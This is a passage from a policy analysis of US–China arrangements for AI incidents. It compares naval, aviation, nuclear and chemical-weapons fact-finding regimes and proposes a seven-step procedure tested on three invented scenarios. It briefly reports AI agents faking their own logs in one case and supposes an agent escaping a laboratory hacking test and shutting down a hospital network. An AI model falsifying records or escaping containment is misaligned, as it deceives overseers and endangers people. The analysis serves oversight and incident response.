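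Naming officials is a weaker explanation, since prosecutors named some in 2021 without stopping any talks. By then such charges had become routine, and the first indictments may have shocked Beijing more than later ones did. Naming an official can still block a channel if that official is the one who would use it. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet the American defence secretary, and Chinese officials pointed to the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018. If the United States sanctioned the Chinese official who staffed the incident channel, it might well lose that channel.

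A truce clearly mattered in 2026. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump wanted purchases of American farm goods. But the 2024 truce did not save the arms control consultations. A truce may protect the summits and trade talks better than the smaller, lower-level dialogues.

Usefulness is harder to score in a table, because a channel useful to both sides may still be worth more to one of them. A government can hurt the other side, with little harm to itself, by suspending a dialogue the other side values, which probably explains much of the 2022 list. The former officials Chow interviewed wanted AI talks because Washington would learn about Chinese weaknesses. If Beijing came to think the incident channel mainly benefited the United States, suspending it would be attractive.

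A government's sense of injury fits these cases as well as territory does. China considered itself the injured party in 1999, 2022 and 2024, as the United States did in 2023. In the three episodes that did not stop talks, China was the accused. An accused government can deny everything and carry on, while an injured one has to show its citizens that it has responded. These few cases cannot separate the two explanations, because territory and injury went together every time.

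The distinction would matter after an AI incident. Nobody died in the autumn of 2026, and nobody accused the United States of attacking China. If an American company's agent shut down a hospital in Chengdu and patients died, China would be the injured party, and Washington would be asking it to believe the deaths were an accident. The 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade is a closer precedent for that than anything that happened in 2026.

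### How much eight cases can show

Beijing did not suspend talks over any of the five strains in the autumn of 2026 (the advisory, the ARTEX alert, Bessent's claim, the chip rule and the Nvidia affair), but five cases are too few to confidently rule out a risk of suspension as high as 45 per cent for each. If each strain independently had that chance of causing a suspension, all five would still pass without one about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

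The five cases were also not independent. They involved the same two presidents and the same truce, within about ten weeks, so they are closer to one observation than to five. A list of famous older disputes, by contrast, exaggerates the danger, because people remember the accusations that stopped talks better than the many that did not.

The 2026 Shenzhen meeting shows that Trump and Xi were willing to see each other, but it is only weak evidence that they would protect an AI channel. Even in the years when talks stopped, the presidents usually kept meeting. Obama went to Beijing six months after the indictments, and Biden met Xi about three months after Pelosi's trip. Governments mostly suspended working groups, hotlines and consultations, which are much more like the incident channel than a summit is.

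The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and foreign competitors of American data centre operators will need their licences in February if the chip rule took effect at once. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Meeks has promised public hearings on Nvidia. Beijing's patience could change considerably by the spring.

### Unofficial talks during the suspensions

Suspensions rarely apply to talks among scholars and former officials. The Brookings–Tsinghua series on AI continued through the disputes of 2022 and 2023, and its participants published a shared glossary of AI terms in 2024. In September 2024, two months after China halted the arms control consultations, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Venice and called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

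Unofficial visitors could sometimes meet people whom American officials could not. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, met Li Shangfu in Beijing, about six weeks after Li had refused to meet the American defence secretary. A White House spokesman, John Kirby, said it was unfortunate that a private citizen could meet Li when the US government could not.

Unofficial talks also produced useful information. Reuters reported that at a meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese scholars and retired officers told Americans that China would not need to threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because it could win without them. But the speakers could not commit the Chinese government, and they may not have known its plans. The State Department said that such meetings could not replace formal negotiations, where participants have the authority to speak for their governments.

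The suspended work mostly had to wait for officials. Professors could not order Chinese police to investigate companies selling the ingredients of fentanyl, the drug behind most American overdose deaths, and a retired admiral could not make a Chinese commander take a call. Cooperation on drugs resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, when Washington also lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute.

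The same limits would apply in an AI incident, though company staff might know more about the technical details than any diplomat. If the cranes at the Chinese port stopped while the incident channel was suspended, a scholar at Brookings could call a colleague at Tsinghua, who might know the right person in a ministry. But neither scholar could get login records from an unwilling government or promise that the attack was over.

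## Fact-finding rules agreed before an incident

Once an incident has happened, each government can see which rules would suit it. When China and WHO negotiated the terms of the COVID-19 study, everyone already knew the investigators would go to Wuhan. Before an incident, neither side knows whether it will be the accused or the victim, so both have a reason to want fair rules.

Governments have agreed in advance on fact-finding rules for incidents involving warships and airliners, for nuclear accidents and for chemical attacks. The United States and China have had their own agreement on safety at sea since 1998. Some of these arrangements have worked much better than others.

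### Warships playing chicken

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance. It also bans mock attacks, aerobatics over the other side's ships and dropping dangerous objects near them.

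The agreement does not provide for investigators. If a Soviet captain came too close, the Americans gathered their own evidence and complained through the naval attachés, the officers who represent a navy at an embassy. The Soviets had no deadline for answering, but officers from both navies met once a year to review the complaints, and they did not publish a verdict.

Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel led the American side at the first review, in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that he told his team to accept that the Russians might be right and to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". When the Soviet admiral's luggage went missing on the way, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The two sides then extended the agreement to merchant ships.

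In the spring of 1980, months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the next review of the agreement, due in Moscow that May. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against this. He said that if the Americans postponed, Moscow could claim that they had broken the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like these. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social events.

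In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the Soviet navy obstructed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley summed up the message as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and Winkler reports that the Soviets did stop. But Soviet divers found the airliner's flight recorders that autumn, and Moscow hid them until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The agreement made the search safer but did not stop the Soviet government from hiding evidence about the shootdown.

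John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Michishita, Swartz and Winkler's *Lessons of the Cold War in the Pacific* calls the agreement a successful way of changing behaviour. Lehman was not a neutral judge, and better relations in the early 1970s probably helped. But he still reported far fewer incidents in 1985, after several years of very bad relations, which suggests that the agreement was partly responsible. Twelve NATO countries, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the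 Soviet Union*.

The agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters Moscow claimed, and the two governments settled the dispute in a separate statement the next year. The reviews later lapsed for several years at a time. Delegations met again in July 2017, but Russian aircraft continued to make unsafe passes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The U.S. Navy blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for a missed meeting in 2020.

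### Air accidents without blame

Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent more accidents, and ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) explicitly excludes apportioning blame or liability. This makes it the best-known model of a no-fault investigation. The procedure for a large airliner works roughly as follows:

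1. The country where the accident happened notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. It may not wait until its information is complete.
2. An authority independent of the country's aviation regulators leads the investigation, separately from any court case.
3. Each of the notified countries may appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.
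4. The representatives may not reveal findings without the consent of the country in charge.
5. The countries involved have 30 days, or 60 if they need longer, to comment on a draft. The investigators must either include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country prefers, attach them to the report.
6. The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, the country in charge must publish a progress statement every year.

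American investigators have already worked in China under these rules. In March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Because Boeing is an American manufacturer, the United States had a right to take part in the investigation. American investigators went to China, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. Two months after the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials believed someone in the cockpit had probably crashed the plane on purpose.

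Annex 13 requires representatives to keep information confidential partly to prevent such leaks. Chinese officials had published a summary of their preliminary report within 30 days, although Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that they could have kept the whole report confidential. The rules had given both countries' experts access to the evidence, but three years after the crash Chinese officials had still not published a final report explaining it to the public.

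Annex 13 works less well when a government caused the crash. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days. Because the crash happened in Iran, Iran led the investigation into what its own forces had done. French experts read the recorders in Paris six months later, with other countries' representatives present. In its final report, Iran attributed the shootdown to human error by an air defence crew, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate. Russia took part in the Dutch technical inquiry into MH17 but rejected its conclusions.

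### A duty to warn the neighbours

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It has 136 parties, including the United States and China, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

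The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The duty covers private companies' reactors as well as the government's own. After notifying others, the country must promptly supply the information they need to protect people, such as the location, the size of the release and the weather forecast. Each government must keep a contact point available at all times.

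The convention does not provide for an investigation. A country has to give the "assumed or established cause", but only as far as it helps others predict the spread of radiation. It can therefore warn others before it knows who was at fault.

Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day it began in 2011, though foreign officials complained about gaps in later information. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did much less in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium and no government reported a release. Scientists later traced the probable source to the area around Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so even the government responsible could argue that it had no duty to report.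 The convention sets no numerical threshold that would settle the argument.

### Sarin in Syria, without a culprit

In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any member state's report of a chemical or biological attack. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance so the UN can assemble a team quickly, but the team still needs permission from whoever controls the site.

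In March 2013, Syria asked the UN to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. France and Britain wanted the UN to investigate other alleged attacks too, and the argument over access lasted nearly five months. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs. The inspectors took another five days to reach the site, a short drive from their hotel.

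Their report of 16 September established that someone had used sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who, but they published the directions from which two of the rockets had come. Outside analysts used these directions to argue that government forces had fired the rockets.

The United States blamed the Syrian government and Russia blamed the rebels. The two countries had nevertheless agreed two days earlier that Syria should give up its chemical weapons, and the Security Council unanimously backed the plan on 27 September. American threats to bomb Syria probably did more to secure the agreement than the inspectors did. But the two powers could disarm Syria without first agreeing on who had fired the rockets. The drawback was that nobody had to answer for the attack. In 2015 the Council created the joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible for later attacks.

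### The collision near Hainan

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed their maritime agreement in January 1998. Despite a superficial resemblance to the US–Soviet agreement, it contains no rules about how ships or aircraft should behave. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), it provides for:

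- an annual meeting, with an agenda that both sides must approve
- working groups of experts on subjects that both sides choose
- special meetings, if both sides want one

The details of the meetings stay confidential, and neither side has to report an incident, preserve evidence or answer a question.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach an official with the authority to discuss the incident. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the best physical evidence, the American plane, but it was full of secret equipment, so any investigator who opened it to study the collision could also learn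 how the Americans spied on China.

Diplomats solved the immediate problem without using the maritime agreement. On 11 April the US ambassador wrote that his country was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance, but he did not accept blame for the collision. China released the crew, and in July it returned the plane in pieces. It asked for about $1 million in costs and refused a US offer of $34,567.

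The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. The next annual meeting, in April 2002, was only the third in over four years. The Office of International Information Programs (2002) described it as "professional and cooperative" and said the officers had identified common ground and remaining differences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* lists the collision among the crises that damaged military relations more widely.

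The annual meetings have also been unreliable since then. In December 2020 Chinese officers did not appear for a video meeting, and each side accused the other of mishandling the agenda, which the agreement requires them to settle by consensus. A year later, the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) announced another video meeting. China cancelled the talks again after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) called the November 2025 session "candid and constructive".

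The US and Chinese defence ministries added rules of behaviour for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China responds that American aircraft should not be flying in the areas where it intercepts them.

### What the better arrangements have in common

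| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Who collects evidence | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour at sea | None, but a yearly review | Each navy | Fewer incidents; reviews continued through the crises of 1980 and 1983 |
| Annex 13, first adopted in 1951 | Civil air accident or serious incident | Notice at once; report in 12 months if possible | The country where it happened, with others present | Good for ordinary accidents; poor when a state was at fault |
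| Early notification, 1986 | Radioactive release that may affect another country | "Forthwith" | The country responsible for the facility | Japan reported Fukushima; nobody reported the ruthenium |
| Secretary-General's mechanism, 1987 | A government's report of a chemical or biological attack | No binding deadline for access | UN-appointed experts | Established that someone used sarin in Syria |
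| US–China maritime agreement, 1998 | None | None, but a yearly meeting | Nobody | Little use in 2001; cancelled meetings |

None of the five assigns blame, so the lack of a public verdict cannot explain why some did better than others. Avoiding a verdict probably makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and Annex 13 also deal with narrow technical subjects, and specialists run them. But the 1998 agreement deals with a narrow technical subject too, and it has done much worse than its Soviet counterpart.

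The American and Soviet navies both sailed the world's oceans and wanted the freedom to do so, whereas the United States and China disagree about whether American surveillance planes and ships should be off China's coast at all. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article opposing a Soviet-style deal with China, argues that the two countries' readings of the law of the sea "cannot be reconciled". Its other objection, that China's navy lacked global reach, is now out of date.

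Another difference is how often the two sides could use the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses ten points to embarrassment when it admits a mistake and gains one point each time the other side admits one later. If there are 20 incidents a year and the other side admits fault in half of them, the government makes up that loss in a year. If there is one incident every five years, it takes a century. Soviet and American captains met constantly, and airlines have accidents and near misses every year, so the officials involved had frequent reasons to protect their reputations.

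These comparisons may overstate the effect of the rules, since governments tend to agree on rules where they already want to cooperate. The best evidence that the rules themselves matter is the 1980 argument in Washington. Senior officers wanted to postpone the review, and Cifrino could point to an existing obligation and the consequences of neglecting it. Without the agreement, postponing would have been an easy way to show displeasure.

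Some crises are too severe for fact-finding rules agreed in advance to work. The United States and Russia agreed in February 2026 to restore a high-level military channel suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). They therefore lacked that channel when Russia invaded Ukraine. The ministerial talks that supported the 2015 US–China cyber hotline ended even without a quarrel.

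### What would carry over to AI incidents

Warships and airliners carry markings that identify them. When Soviet ships harassed the *Harlan County*, both navies knew whose ships they were, so they could leave blame aside and discuss the manoeuvre. After an AI incident, the main dispute may be over who operated the system. A rule for AI incidents would therefore need a trigger that officials can recognise without knowing who was responsible, like the one in the nuclear convention. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested a trigger that would qualify, an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites, though officials would still have to agree on how serious the intrusion must be.

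Annex 13 contains a rule that would fit the Medicare case almost exactly. If a country does not know that a serious aviation incident has happened on its territory, the country that registered or operated the aircraft must tell that country about it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the US government would have had to notify Australia and share whatever information it had, assuming OpenAI had told the government.

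That assumption is a weak point, because private companies run most of the systems. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades by having airlines and manufacturers supply technical advisers, who work under their government's representative. Boeing's engineers have an interest in the outcome, but they know the aircraft, and investigators from other countries can check their work. Engineers from OpenAI or DeepSeek could play the same role. The nuclear convention also makes governments responsible for warning others about accidents at private facilities. Under a similar rule for AI, neither Washington nor Beijing could excuse its silence by saying that a company had caused the incident, but both would first need the reporting laws that Triolo called for.

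Investigators from several countries can listen to a flight recorder together because regulators required the airline to install a standard one before the crash. AI agents have no equivalent. Each company decides what its logs contain, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had faked some of the records. Under Annex 13, a country can ask for wreckage to be left undisturbed until its representative arrives. A similar request could prevent the routine deletion of an AI company's logs if it arrived in time.

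Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI incidents than it was for the navies. Weinel could tell his officers to ignore secrets because both sides had seen the manoeuvres they were discussing. An AI agent's full log, like the EP-3, may contain secrets the other side has not seen, including which software flaws the agent knew about, how well it reasons and where its safeguards fail. Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings from the public, but each government would most want to keep an AI log from the other government's experts.

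The nuclear convention's narrower requirement is more promising. The victim of a radioactive release needs to know where the cloud is going but doesn't need to know how the reactor works. Similarly, the engineers at the Chinese port could use the intruding agent's addresses without seeing the rest of its log.

Keeping verdicts private would also be harder than in 1980, when the two navies controlled most of the evidence about their encounters. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and journalists can now publish an attribution at any time, and prosecutors can bring charges. The governments could promise only that their own officials would not use the meetings to announce a culprit. Annex 13 already works this way, since courts can assign blame while the safety investigation continues separately.

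AI incidents may at least be common enough for American and Chinese officials to get used to handling them together. Most of the cases behind OpenAI's notifications to more than 100 organisations were probably minor, and cases like these would be good practice for officials who have never worked together. If the two governments use the incident channel only for catastrophes, these officials may first speak to each other during one.

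## A fact-finding procedure for AI incidents, tested on three scenarios

American and Chinese researchers have published several proposals for handling AI incidents and hacking accusations. Most of the proposals would have officials establish the facts before arguing about blame, but there is much less agreement about who, if anyone, should assign it.

### Proposals for the incident channel

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed something close to what the two governments agreed to in September. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts about malfunctions, stolen models or AI systems that attack infrastructure. The line would be "not a venue for attribution", and the governments would use other channels to discuss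 incidents clearly caused by a state.

That exclusion would keep the worst disputes out of the channel, but officials would struggle to apply it on the first day, when nobody knows whether a state was involved. If US officials suspected China, they might have to stop using the channel when they most needed a reply.

Elmgren and Koh want civilians at both ends, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts. The existing military telephone link also needs 48 hours' notice for a call. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, helped by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator.

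Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a broader standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. They modelled it on the 1998 maritime agreement, which is surprising because meetings under that agreement were cancelled. But they borrow its regular schedule and narrow scope, which are worth copying.

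Other writers propose less ambitious steps. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and open-source policy and pairs senior officials with technical experts. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, and argues for judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, calls for "a habit of talking".

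Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing advanced models or for diplomacy about their risks, and China has a similar problem.

### Proposals for deciding who was responsible

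Microsoft paid researchers at RAND to consider an independent body for attributing cyberattacks. Their report, *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), proposed a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. A victim would ask for an investigation, and a team of usually fewer than ten people would examine the evidence. The parties concerned could respond before the findings were published, and members who disagreed could record a minority opinion.

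Governments could volunteer information but could not be members. Davis and colleagues gave three reasons:

- Governments often rely on secret evidence that they will not show.
- They make accusations for political purposes.
- They would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

These are good reasons, but leaving out governments does not remove their influence. The RAND team named Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Huawei and ZTE as possible sources of members. Like the Chinese members of the WHO team, a Huawei engineer would have to keep living in China, even after blaming Beijing.

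The most detailed Chinese proposals concern hacking in general and predate the AI talks. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, wanted a United Nations body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted Washington to consider waiting before publishing an accusation, so that the two governments could talk first. His chapter appears in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint project with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

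The American and Chinese participants in that project also broadly accepted a procedure in which the accuser would complain privately, and the accused government would investigate, report back and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. If it showed no good will within a set time, the accuser could go public. This seems the most promising of the Chinese-backed ideas, because it delays a public accusation without forbidding it. Its weakness is that the accused government investigates itself. The authors thought Washington would be unlikely to accept it without credible assurances that Beijing would take the complaints seriously.

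In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr was sceptical of central bodies. She pointed out that a new institution would take significant time to set up, while companies and think tanks are often faster and more detailed than governments. The ARTEX attacks support her view, since three companies published findings within about six weeks. But none of those findings gave Beijing a reason to accept blame.

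According to *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), an agreement between the two governments would need, besides speed, a method for finding violations that both sides approve. The guilty side would also have to accept the result and admit what it had done. Russia's response to the MH17 findings suggests that this is too much to expect, so a workable procedure probably has to do without a joint verdict.

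### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure combines these proposals with lessons from the earlier cases. "New" marks a rule that none of the proposals contains.

| Step | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The government of the country where the system was running warns the other. The notice admits no fault. | Published; the wording about fault is new |
| 2. Deadline | A company tells its government within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and the government tells the other side within 24 more. If lives are at risk, both do so at once. | 72 hours comes from a US state law; the rest is new |
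| 3. Logs | Both sides keep their logs and lodge fingerprints of them with a third party. | New |
| 4. Panel | Experts from both countries and elsewhere report what happened, but not who was to blame. | Adapted from published proposals and air accident rules |
| 5. Judgement | Neither government publicly names a culprit for 60 days, unless the attack continues. Each may then publish its own view. | The waiting period is published; its length and the exception are new |
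| 6. Open channel | Warnings continue throughout the dispute. | Adapted from a published proposal |
| 7. Fallback | If officials stop talking, scholars and engineers named in advance take over the technical exchange. | Published in outline; naming people in advance is new |

The notice should cover a wide range of incidents. The September proposal included warnings about rogue agents anywhere in the world and about autonomous actions that the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Stating that the notice is not an admission of fault would help a government's lawyers approve it quickly. Washington set a precedent when it settled with Iran over the 1988 shootdown, paying without admitting liability.

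New York's RAISE Act gives AI companies about 72 hours to report serious incidents, and Chinese rules also require rapid reporting, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Under the deadlines in the table, a government in Australia's position would have heard about the Medicare intrusion by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email. The deadlines would not have shortened the eight weeks that passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion.

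A log's fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents that does not reveal them. One common method produces a 64-character code, however large the log. If twenty companies each filed one code a day with, say, a Swiss university, the codes would total less than half a megabyte a year. Filing daily matters because a company that wanted to falsify a log would have to do it before the next code was due, possibly before it knew there was an incident to hide. But fingerprints would not have exposed the records that the agents faked in the Hugging Face case.

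This step would require more of Chinese companies than of American ones. In *Dark models* (2026), Lee, IST's deputy director for technology and geopolitics in Asia, says that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products. The step would also achieve little with downloaded models, because the developer has no log of their use.

The panel would report which systems an agent entered, when, with what commands and, if the logs record it, which model the agent ran on. It would not address whether anyone was negligent or whether a state gave orders. It could mark a question "not yet investigated", as the WHO team should have done with the Wuhan laboratories. Members who disagreed could say so, as in the RAND proposal.

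The judgement comes later and separately because it involves more than evidence. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) explains that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal, policy and political questions. Each government would answer the four attribution questions one by one, with a confidence level for each. Sixty days is a guess based on the Hugging Face case, in which outside investigators reported six weeks after the attack ended. The rule would bind officials but not companies or newspapers.

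The sixth step requires only that warnings continue. This is narrower than an earlier recommendation in War on the Rocks that US–China talks on cyber norms should continue through times of tension. A government could still cancel a meeting or send a delegation home, since it needs some way to show anger and this does less harm than leaving a warning unread.

For the fallback, Levite and colleagues suggested unofficial channels that both leaderships acknowledge. Some people already have suitable contacts. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described travelling to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. They went as researchers, not government representatives, so they could pass on technical information but not promise anything.

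The procedure leaves some choices open. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven decisions that designers of a reporting system must make, including whether reporters can stay anonymous and whether near misses count. Anonymity matters here because an employee whose company is hiding an incident needs a safe way to report it.

### Who would hold the evidence

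Three invented incidents show how much depends on where the evidence is:

| Incident | American side | Chinese side | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US laboratory's agent disables a Chinese hospital network | The agent's instructions, logs and training records | The hospital's records of the intrusion | Possibly internet providers in between |
| A Chinese open-weight model appears to contain stolen US weights | The original model, its secret markers and access logs | Training records and staff messages | Anyone can download the suspect model |
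| An outbreak may have involved AI | Conversations with American models; DNA orders | Patient samples, hospital records, conversations with Chinese models; DNA orders | DNA companies in other countries |

### An American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital

In one scenario, an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory's hacking test on a Sunday night and shuts down the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. Doctors cannot see patients' records, and two people die. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA a similar example of what the channel should cover.

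If the laboratory notices on Monday morning, the procedure works quite well. Lives are at risk, so the laboratory and Washington pass on the warning at once. By the afternoon the hospital's engineers know which addresses to block and what the agent changed. The panel can later compare the laboratory's record of each command with the hospital's record of its effect. Anyone who altered one set of records would have had to make it match another they could not see.

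The laboratory would gain most from refusing to cooperate. Its logs could become evidence in a lawsuit, and foreign experts would learn from them how capable its model is. Washington would have a reason to refuse if the laboratory had been running the test for an intelligence agency. That refusal would make an accident look like an attack. Hospital managers who had ignored security updates might also want to keep investigators out.

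To limit the exposure of secrets, the panel's members from other countries could read the logs at the laboratory, as the outside investigators read transcripts at OpenAI, and tell both governments only what was relevant to the incident. Beijing would have to trust these members, but that is easier than trusting the laboratory.

The procedure fails if the laboratory does not notice the attack, because the hospital would then see an unexplained attack from American addresses. The panel also cannot prove that no American official asked for the attack. It might find evidence of a test and no record of an order, but a sceptic in Beijing would reply that such an order would not be logged. After two deaths, Chinese officials would also find it very hard to say nothing about blame for 60 days.

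### American weights in a Chinese model

An American developer has trained its model to give unusual answers to secret questions. A Chinese company then releases an open-weight model, and the developer finds that it gives the same answers.

The developer could make this evidence much more convincing by lodging a fingerprint of the questions and answers with the third party when it trained its model. Nobody could then claim that the developer had searched the Chinese model for odd answers and invented the questions afterwards. If an unrelated model would give the expected answer to each question one time in 1,000, it would match all three by chance about one time in a billion. The panel could run the test itself, because everyone has the suspect model.

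The Chinese company would have the most to lose from cooperating, because its training records and messages might show how it got the weights. Beijing could use its data law to withhold them and would risk little by doing so. The American developer might also be reluctant, since an inquiry could expose its poor security.

In this scenario, the panel can't fully separate facts from blame. It can describe an intrusion into a hospital without accusing a government, but a finding that "this model contains the American company's weights" is already close to an accusation. That finding also leaves out the most important fact, which is how the model's developer got the weights.

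The notice also achieves less, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas blocking an address can save a hospital. Elmgren and Koh count theft by third parties as a shared risk, while MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy out of the talks. A sensible compromise would be to argue about the theft in the trade talks and use the incident channel to warn of what the model can do. Elmgren and Koh note that after the May summit Bessent expected talks on a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups, so both governments may see some use in such warnings.

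### An outbreak that may have involved AI

In one of the scenarios, hospitals in Guangzhou report an unusual pneumonia, and scientists suspect that somebody engineered the virus. Chinese commentators claim that an American AI model helped, while American officials suspect a Chinese laboratory.

Nobody would know for weeks whether this was an AI incident, so no one would have to send a notice and the deadlines would not start. The governments could partly fix this by letting either one request the preservation of logs on suspicion alone. AI developers in both countries could then search stored conversations for the virus's distinctive DNA or RNA sequence and report only whether they had found a match. A match would be important evidence, but the lack of one would mean little because the designer might never have typed the sequence.

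Almost every party would have a reason to refuse. China would hold the patient samples, as it did in 2020, and might fear that they would implicate one of its laboratories. An American developer whose model had helped would face large lawsuits. DNA companies would worry about their customers' privacy, and governments might have secret biodefence work to protect. Even an innocent party would hesitate for these reasons, as the cooperation model predicts.

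The procedure does worst in the outbreak scenario. Sixty days is far too short, since it took 15 years to prove the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Digital fingerprints protect data but not blood samples, which people can destroy or let spoil. A panel of computer specialists would lack the expertise to investigate an outbreak, and a second international report alongside WHO's might only let each side quote the one it prefers. It would probably be better to leave the outbreak to WHO and use the AI procedure only to preserve logs.

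### Would cooperation expose intelligence sources?

No American intelligence agency would show a Chinese engineer how it had learned who ordered an attack, so the panel works from the logs of companies and victims. Each government keeps its intelligence for its own later judgement. Davis and colleagues argued that private investigators can often learn a lot without secret evidence.

The 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, one of their examples, also shows the limit of this reply. A group of security companies published a detailed technical study of the attack but did not say that North Korea had sponsored it. The FBI did blame North Korea but withheld some of its evidence. The procedure would leave the question of whether a state directed an incident similarly unsettled.

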